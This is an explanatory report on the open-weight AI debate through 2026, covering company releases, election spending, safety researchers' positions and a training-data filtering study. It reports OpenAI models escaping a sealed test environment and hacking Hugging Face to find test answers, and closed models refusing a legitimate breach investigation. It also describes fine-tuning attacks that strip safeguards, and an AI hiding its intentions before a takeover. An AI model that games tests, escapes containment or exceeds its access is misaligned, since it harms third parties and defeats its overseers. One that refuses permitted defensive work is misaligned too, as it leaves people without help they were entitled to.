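Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, signed Mozilla's 2023 statement alongside LeCun, and the initiative signed the March 2024 joint letter to the Commerce Department. Neither the Free Software Foundation nor the Software Freedom Conservancy appears to have signed either document. They are also not among the 31 commenters whose NTIA filings the Open Source Initiative summarised, though the summary covered only a selection of the filings.

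Neither group seems to have explained its absence. Timing may be part of the reason, because the foundation announced its working group seven months after the NTIA deadline. The foundation would also have found the letters hard to sign, because they praised "open" models in terms loose enough to include Llama.

In October 2024 it did join one forum where AI safety was the main subject, a consortium of more than 600 institutions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it promised to argue there for users' freedom.

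In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation also urged Anthropic and other developers who train on large internet datasets to give users their trained models, settings and source code under a free licence, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026). Meta and its allies did not ask for this. The foundation said it rarely sues, but that if it sued over its copyrights, it would demand users' freedom as part of any settlement.

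## What companies released and paid for

Mistral's chief executive signed Mozilla's statement on openness in October 2023. A few months later, as the British think tank Chatham House noted, Mistral kept its best new model, Mistral Large, closed. Customers and rivals could learn more about the company's plans from that decision than from the signature, though the decision broke no promise.

In 2023, Meta was the best-known open developer and OpenAI the best-known closed one. By the autumn of 2026, both had published some models and kept others closed, as Google was already doing in 2024.

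### Meta closes a model and then opens one

Mark Zuckerberg published Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with an essay making his commercial case for open models. Understanding AI judged the model slightly weaker than the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta was not giving away a technical lead. A year later, in the essay "Personal Superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced systems would bring new safety problems and that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it published. Seger and colleagues had argued much the same in 2023. Zuckerberg did not say how Meta would decide which systems to withhold.

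On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The model ran in Meta's own apps, and a few selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) called this arrangement more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised to include open models in the Muse family later, and that the Llama models had met with a middling reaction. The Next Web (2026) doubted that Meta was withholding the weights only temporarily, and offered the "more candid reading" that Meta wanted to keep its technical advances from competitors.

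On 10 August, Meta again released an open model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger, closed Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the release to argue that American developers faced disadvantages against Chinese ones, for example in training data, and that policy should reduce them.

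Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) lists 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Nathan Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open models that would have been ahead of the best Western one that week without Muse Spark Open and a model from the startup Reflection.

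*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Safety training protects little once the weights are public. Meeting the thresholds matters more, but Meta set them and judged its own model against them.

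Caution and competition would both lead a company to launch a model closed, wait some months and then publish weights from the same family, much as Google had suggested to NTIA in 2024. The releases therefore do not show why Meta waited. They do show that Meta does not publish everything it builds, and that people who concluded in April that it had permanently given up open weights were wrong. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights could not have shown this, since Muse Spark was still closed when Meta signed it.

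### DeepSeek and OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI said in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and that it would share access to its models instead. Goldman (2025) recalled in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that one reason the company gave for keeping weights private was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. Critics of Meta made a similar argument in late 2024, after Chinese researchers adapted Llama for military work.

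On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of r1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1. Both models work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek also released distilled versions, the smallest of which could run on a phone. Three days later, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in its post *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) that open models would be an important part of the competition between the United States and China.

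After DeepSeek gave away a strong model, r1, American developers could no longer expect to keep such models from Chinese companies by withholding their own weights. There were also signs that DeepSeek had trained r1 partly on o1's outputs, which would mean it had learned from a closed model without having the weights. The release had a commercial effect too, because businesses that wanted to keep their data in-house could now use r1, and OpenAI had nothing comparable to offer them.

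Meta told NTIA in 2024 that American open models served the national interest, and after r1, companies with closed models began to say so too. At the end of January 2025, Sam Altman answered a question on Reddit about releasing weights. He wrote that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and the matter was not the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later accounts often leave out these qualifications.

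Two months later he announced an open model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said open models would spread "democratic AI" around the world, while closed models would protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse. He was using China as an argument for both open and closed models. Naveen Rao of Databricks told Goldman that OpenAI was "definitely talking out of both sides". He expected the company to release a model big enough to interest developers but not good enough to compete with its paid models.

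OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. The larger version runs on a single Nvidia data-centre chip and the smaller one on a laptop. Altman presented gpt-oss as a free system created in the United States and "based on democratic values". OpenAI kept the training data secret and declined to publish comparisons with Chinese open models, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). The analyst Dylan Patel said OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components, so they gave away none of its own inventions. GPT-5, released the same month, stayed closed.

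Altman's remark led to a release, and Rao was right about what kind it would be. OpenAI was now willing to publish some weights, but still not those of its best models.

The release did not win back the developers who had moved to Chinese models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking probably exaggerates their share of the whole market, because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or whose employers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

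*Kimi K3*, a July 2026 Interconnects post by Lambert, argues that Chinese laboratories needed to publish weights to get attention and feedback, especially from developers in San Francisco. Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had spoken publicly about open models until that month, when Xi Jinping committed the country to them in a speech. If he is right, Washington was treating openness as a Chinese national strategy well before Beijing announced one.

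### Money in the 2026 elections

Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took. Election filings are more revealing because a political committee must name the candidate it supports or opposes. Much of the AI money in 2026 went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

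There were two main networks. The figures in the table come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Axios (2026), *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*; Anthropic's own announcement (2026); and Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
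| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's non-profit arm; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Funds | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | More than $80 million raised by its non-profit arm by June 2026 |
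| Spending on Alex Bores, a New York candidate | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Andreessen had cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers in 2023, but by 2026 he and his business partner were funding the same political network as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, they could work together because the network mainly aimed to block state AI laws. Its aims did not depend on whether anyone published weights. Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

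Anthropic gave money to Public First Action in February and July on the condition that the group not use it to influence elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) shows how easily people missed this condition. The condition is real, but money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's personal gift had no such limit.

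When it announced the second gift, Anthropic listed the policies it wanted, including independent testing, tighter controls on chip exports and measures against distillation. The list does not mention open weights. Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and governments could use that power to decide whether a company may publish a very capable model.

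The networks' largest fight was over Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge put their combined spending on him at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Stan's two figures add up to slightly more. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

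After that, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. By late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was judging it by whether it won races, and donations to candidates who would win anyway can still buy goodwill in the next Congress.

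The filings do not show everything. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but this total combines money from opposing sides.

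### Dean Ball's change of side

Dean Ball, who had estimated the balance of opinion in NTIA's docket, moved from university research centres to the White House and then to OpenAI. His public view of open weights changed over that period.

In February 2024, Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He assumed that open-source AI was a "net positive for the world in terms of both innovation and safety". Late that year he dismissed the alarm over Chinese military researchers using Llama. In *On Civilizational Triumph*, he wrote that he still believed the core of his case for open models but that "some of my thinking has changed". In 2025 he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models.

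In June 2026 Dean Ball announced that he would lead Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team on policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. Before he started, he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but said the economics and the national security realities were "pretty rough" for the next few years. He hoped the big American laboratories would keep publishing some weights. He was also optimistic about open models for robots, reasoning that a lawnmower manufacturer, for example, would not train its own.

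The following month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones. Ball wrote on 17 July that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and training. He reasoned that a closed laboratory spends billions on a model and recovers them from customers who pay a premium while that model is the best. In June he had written that this period lasts only a few months, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. If people can soon download something nearly as good for free, the premium disappears sooner, investors expect lower returns, and the next model is harder to finance. Eventually, perhaps only governments would pay for the most advanced models. Ball called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing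 the race*.

Critics pointed out that Ball was counting only progress at the frontier. Neil Chilson, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that using AI to solve problems is progress too, and that open models bring AI to people who could never afford the best closed ones. Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reports that Ball accepted that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones but stood by his claim that they slow progress at the frontier.

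Lambert, who favours open models, accepted the economic argument ("He is right") but disagreed that it was bad news. He doubted the effect would keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also welcomed some slowing of AI development, because it would give society more time and leave less power with a few laboratories. If the two of them are right about the mechanism, open weights slow development slightly, a weaker form of the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

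Ball also wrote that Washington did not need to ban Chinese models, because agencies could create enough regulatory doubt to make banks and other regulated companies avoid them. The AI Daily Brief and Chizhik treated this as a prediction, but Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, described it as a proposal that he withdrew after Yann LeCun and Martin Casado objected. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, agreed with OpenAI's president about state laws, but Casado and Ball argued publicly about open weights.

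Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. The implied charge of self-interest has some force, because Ball's clearest doubts about open weights all came after he had accepted the job at OpenAI. But his thinking had begun to change in 2024, and OpenAI may have hired him partly for views he already held. Lambert, who had no stake in OpenAI, accepted the same economic reasoning. OpenAI's own conduct is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. Within two weeks of Ball's post, the company signed the letter in favour of open weights, although it still made its money from closed models.

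Forlini found a business interest behind nearly every company's opposition to a ban on Chinese models. She was probably right, but large companies have so many interests that a reporter can usually find one that fits any position they take. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow. Looking only for motives can also keep it shallow, because the truth of Ball's argument about investment doesn't depend on who employed him.

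### Bond prices after open and closed releases

Ball's argument is about what investors expect, and Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University had already looked for signs of their expectations in the bond market. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), he studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and measured how yields on long-term US government bonds (roughly the interest rate the government pays to borrow) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it.

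Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered almost entirely closed models, had found only the fall. Björkegren also tested other explanations for the difference between open and closed releases. A model's strength and its distance from the frontier had no meaningful effect. Among the open models, it did not matter whether a Chinese company had made them.

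The meaning of the result is much less clear. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect faster growth, and also when they think extreme abundance or human extinction has become more likely, since either would give them less reason to save. A rise after open releases could therefore support either side of the dispute over open weights. Björkegren also suggests that companies may be borrowing to build on open models, which would count against Ball, at least for investment outside the big laboratories. Shares in American AI companies may have done worse around open releases, which would support Ball, but Björkegren thought those results too noisy to rely on.

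The windows around the releases also overlap. Each covers 31 trading days, so the 47 windows add up to 1,457 days, about twice as many as the whole period contained. Many days therefore count towards both an open release and a closed one, and Björkegren can separate the two effects only by assuming that they add together. He also has to assume that companies did not choose release dates in ways connected to other financial news. The difference between open and closed releases held up better in his checks than the rise after open releases did. His data end in 2025, before Kimi K3, so they cannot show how investors react when an open model comes within a few months of the best closed ones.

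## Disagreement among AI safety researchers

Dean Ball's critics mostly argued about money, but people who feared AI itself also disagreed about open weights. In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked for the leaders of the opposition to open weights and found nobody who admitted to being one. He thought it reasonable to suspect AI safety groups, but reported that most had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would end open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage.

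There were exceptions, such as Holly Elmore's protest against Meta in 2023 and the Center for AI Policy's request to NTIA in 2024 to keep high-risk weights private. Safety researchers who took a position mostly gave one or more of four answers: withhold the most dangerous models, keep weights open because safety research needs them, test every capable model before release, or worry less about misuse than about a few organisations controlling AI.

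### Withholding the most dangerous models

Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors made the case for withholding weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. That case is strongest where attackers gain more from a model than defenders do. In *AISN #78*, an August 2026 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety gives the example of a pandemic. If someone released a deadly pathogen, an advanced model could help scientists develop a vaccine, but the work would take a long time and many people would die first.

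Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared this worry in July 2024, although he began *Some thoughts on open-source AI* by saying that people should have a strong prior in favour of open source. He expected attack to outpace defence in the long run, above all in biology. Ideally, he wrote, open models would stay a year or two behind closed ones so that the world could prepare, and he thought they were already that far behind. If they seemed likely to catch up, he wanted a mandatory period in which defenders could use a new model before its developer published the weights. Two years later the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, so by Ngo's standard the case for a waiting period has become much stronger.

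One of the harshest attacks on the evidence for withholding weights appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation about biological weapons in the paper by Seger and colleagues. The writer questioned whether models added any information and whether information was the main obstacle to making such weapons, as Kapoor and colleagues would a few months later. Textbooks explain how atomic bombs work, for example, but few people can get refined uranium.

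1a3orn concluded that no citation gave good evidence. The best were Anthropic's summaries of tests whose data outsiders could not see, and the rest relied on one experiment without a control group. 1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the weak papers. But 1a3orn described Seger's group as wanting a ban, when the group had mainly advised developers to hold back some future models.

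LessWrong readers gave this attack on their own side 193 points, the most among the leading posts in the site's *Open Source AI* list. They evidently thought the criticism worth hearing, though the votes don't show that they agreed with it.

### Keeping weights open for safety research

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thought that restricting open weights would make AI more dangerous. In *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), he argued that people would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want, through experiments rather than a theoretical breakthrough. Most of these experiments require access to a model's weights, and testing a new way to control the model often means changing them.

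Millidge argued that if releases of large models had stopped in 2019, researchers could still have studied BERT, an early language model from Google. But they would have lost almost all the recent work on the insides of language models, which used GPT-2 and Llama. He guessed that even the largest AI companies each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability. Universities and hobbyists had far more, and their ideas were more varied because they did not all follow the same few teams.

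He also argued that a ban on open weights would hinder safety research more than the effort to build stronger models. A large company can train its own models, and a startup can build most products on an API, so a ban would slow them only a little. But it would stop the work of most safety researchers outside the companies. If he is right, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction should oppose a ban.

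The argument is stronger for small models than for very large ones, since few academics can afford the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Millidge also said he would change his mind if open models began to lead the field, or if developers released agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet by themselves.

In July 2026, closed models from OpenAI broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, according to the Center for AI Safety. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because closed models' security filters had blocked its questions. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports this as one of the safety advantages of open models.

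### Testing before release

In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks borrowed a procedure from cryptography. People who find a flaw in an encryption method usually warn those affected, give them time to fix it and then publish the details. Google allowed 90 days for this after it broke SHA-1, an ageing method of checking that files are genuine.

Under Marks's plan, evaluators would fine-tune a new model, connect it to other tools, including the best closed models, and report any serious harms that nobody could cause before. Governments and companies would then strengthen their defences, for example by requiring all sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, after which the developer could publish the weights. There would be no deadline, unlike in cryptography, and a developer could never publish a model whose dangers nobody could defend against.

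Marks thought people who disagreed about the danger could agree on this plan. Developers would test their models and publish them if they proved harmless, as open source advocates expected, or keep them private if they proved dangerous, as safety researchers expected. He thought Meta could have tested and published Llama 2 this way. But he endorsed the plan only about 50 percent, because a few evaluators might miss something that millions of users would find, and a harmless model might become dangerous when combined with a better one released months later. He also thought it was reasonable to guess that the plan would amount to a ban "with extra steps" within a few years. A reader replied that it would do so immediately, because nobody can show that a model enables no new harms at all.

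Ngo took the idea of a disclosure period from Marks but wanted a fixed length, because he expected bureaucracy and special interests to drag out an open-ended process. By July 2026 Anthropic was also asking for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay on the Center for AI Safety's expert commentary site, AI Frontiers, disagreed with the whole approach. It argued that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. Regulators would then have to prove that waiting was necessary, whereas Marks would make developers wait until the world was ready.

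### Concentrated power

Ngo thought the danger from terrorists was real but easy to exaggerate. He was also not very worried about open models spreading across the internet by themselves, because he doubted they would gain much power that way. He worried more about AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions that had deployed them. However, he did not think wide access solved every problem of power, and he feared that a state such as North Korea could become able to kill billions of people.

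Some safety researchers hoped that one careful developer would build a dominant, well-behaved AI before anyone else could build a bad one. Open weights make this harder, which Millidge saw as an advantage, because the plan works only if the developer is extremely competent and chooses values that are good for everybody. He doubted both.

The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, reached a similar view by thinking about accidents. He believed AI might soon be very dangerous, but called open weights the mildest of the risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff were testing a new model, much as the attack on Hugging Face had begun.

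In October 2026, Elizabeth Seger called preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, and she also spoke of treating the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor*. These views are compatible with wanting developers to withhold some models, as her 2023 paper had advised.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander also saw the appeal of owning an AI, which he compared to being a free yeoman rather than a corporate serf. He thought open weights would probably not last, but he did not want safety groups to campaign against them. His argument in Astral Codex Ten was mainly political. He believed the public hates preparing for disasters and overreacts after they happen, so safety groups should demand early action only where responding after the first small disaster would be too late.

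A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Hacking does not, because criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then step in. He thought the same was probably true of biological attacks, since AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to cause a panic and a ban. He was somewhat reassured by Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median number of deaths is zero.

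The median offers little reassurance, because the danger comes almost entirely from rare attacks that kill enormous numbers of people. Alexander himself also objected that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for models already published.

He had been less relaxed in 2016, when he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time they imagined AI as a clever algorithm that would let anyone who had it compete with the leading laboratories. Training turned out to need huge amounts of computing power, so people who download a model can use it but cannot easily build the next one.

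danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, made a similar case in November for leaving open weights alone. This LessWrong writer, who disclosed working for a company that serves open-weight models, wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The most urgent danger was AI that improves itself, and open models were neither capable enough to do that nor in the hands of people with enough computing power. Both writers rely on a gap between open and closed models. Alexander put it at about six months and expected it to stay there, while danielms thought it was probably widening in AI research.

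### Safer open models

Hedlin proposed that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, which it would pay only once their open models met set standards of performance and safety. He wanted government agencies that need to run or adapt their own models to prefer secure American open ones. He also suggested that laboratories with closed models sell other American companies the right to train open models on their outputs.

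He thought this would also help diplomacy. If the United States had no leading open models, China might see American safety proposals as an attempt to damage its industry. If both countries had them, both would be accepting comparable limits. He also wanted Washington to share safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Without such sharing, a safer American model would do little to stop a criminal who could download a less safe Chinese one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel similarly complained that governments were promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed.

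Hedlin's plan also depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The best-known attempt to build one, described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), brought together two sides of the dispute. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, which had lobbied in Brussels for open developers, and from the UK's AI Security Institute. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea, her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the training, and Stephen Casper of the institute led the attacks on the finished models.

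Developers usually add safeguards after training, but these leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it in the first place. A program searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats, and about 92 percent of documents passed. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. For the main part of training, however, the researchers skipped that second check and dropped every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

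Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could score 46 percent just by picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

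The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

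A filtered model could still answer the questions when the researchers gave it the relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, so an attacker could run longer ones. O'Brien and colleagues thought good data would be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. They also warned that their models were weaker than others of the same size and that different attacks might work better.

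Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suspected this was because precise facts come from a small number of documents. Hacking ability, the main worry about open models in 2026, would probably be hard to filter out. Finding flaws in programs takes much the same knowledge as writing programs, so removing that knowledge could ruin the model's ability to program.

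Other methods are at an earlier stage. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a late 2025 talk to safety researchers, Casper said that safeguards added after training usually survived only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. He suggested that developers could publish most of a model but keep some of its layers behind an API, and that watermarks could help investigators trace altered copies. He also wanted testers to attack the weights directly before release. Anthropic has pointed to its research with the company AE Studio on modular training. In October 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review cited a recent preprint that found no approach able to withstand every tampering attack.

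### Trust and recruitment

Marks wrote in 2023 that the safety community's opposition to open source was causing "a lot of animosity". In a footnote to *Thoughts on open source AI*, he added that safety concerns had struggled to gain traction at MIT. He guessed that this was because open source ideas were influential there and "all the open source people currently hate the AI safety people".

A commenter on the forum thread *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* reported regularly meeting people who believed that safety researchers were very afraid of the open models of the day. The commenter thought this belief was false, but also one of the few major ideas that kept people from looking into AI safety at all. Ngo saw "a breakdown of trust" between safety people and accelerationists, who want faster AI progress, behind the 2024 fights over rules. However, he had talked to many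 people on all sides and found nearly all of them thoughtful and genuine.

These accounts come from participants in safety forums, and none includes a count of people who stayed away. Some people worked on both sides. O'Brien received part of his funding for the filtering study from the ERA:AI Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for new AI safety researchers. Casper, who had spent years trying to make safeguards more robust, told safety researchers that it was hard to overstate the benefits of open weights, because they spread power and make safety research possible. In the same talk, he pointed out that about 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards were publicly available on Hugging Face.

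Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, gave a guest lecture to Harvard's AI safety class in October 2026. He listed his reasons for building such models in his slides, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The first was that AI needs more openness "to foster safety and long-term innovation". Another was that he had not been an AI insider when he started, and open models offered him a different career path.

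## Open letters of July 2026

In 2023, the letter asking for a pause and the letters defending open models came out weeks or months apart, and mostly different people signed them. In July 2026, two letters on the same subjects came out four days apart. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked it to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. OpenAI backed both letters, while Anthropic backed only the employees' letter.

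### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

On 16 July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Within days, parts of the Trump administration were again considering measures that would amount to a ban on Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials had tried to introduce such measures several times in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they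 guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who wanted light regulation blocked these ideas, but some of these opponents had since left the government.

The New York Times reported that President Trump's chief of staff and his Treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating what to do. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists the options as sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule against American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The cloud rule would probably have had the most effect. Few organisations own the hardware to run such a large model, so most American users would need a cloud company to run it. The trade blacklist, the Entity List, looks weaker, because Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was already on it and Americans could still download and run its GLM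 models.

The officials worried more about China than about openness. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one expert said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. But a ban on Chinese models would have removed most of the best open models.

The administration also objected to how Moonshot had made K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that an accusation of theft let officials punish particular Chinese companies while still defending open weights in general.

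### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day Moonshot released K3, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, although it did not yet know what had attacked it. OpenAI later said that a combination of its models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

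The company's staff wanted to use language models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through APIs, but the providers' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked requests containing real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. No stolen credentials left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the closed models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

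The incident suited supporters of open weights, since a closed developer's models had done the damage and an open model had helped investigate it. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed company could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders and giving them a model that refuses less, as Anthropic already did in its Project Glasswing programme. But the defenders would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. People who wanted AI development to slow down also cited the break-in, because OpenAI had lost control of its models.

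### What the companies asked for

Twenty-five organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) at its launch. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

The signers began by citing the open source programmers of the 1980s and wrote that the United States now faced a similar choice about AI. Most of their arguments were about business. They argued that open models let a company use a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Open models also create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, they wrote, and let customers keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

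The signers asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, and no signer had to promise to publish anything. Google could therefore sign even though it had told NTIA in 2024 that some future models might need a presumption against release.

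The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Their argument is mainly about computer security, where defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find. The letter does not mention biological weapons or an AI that escapes human control, the cases in which safety researchers most doubt that access helps defenders.

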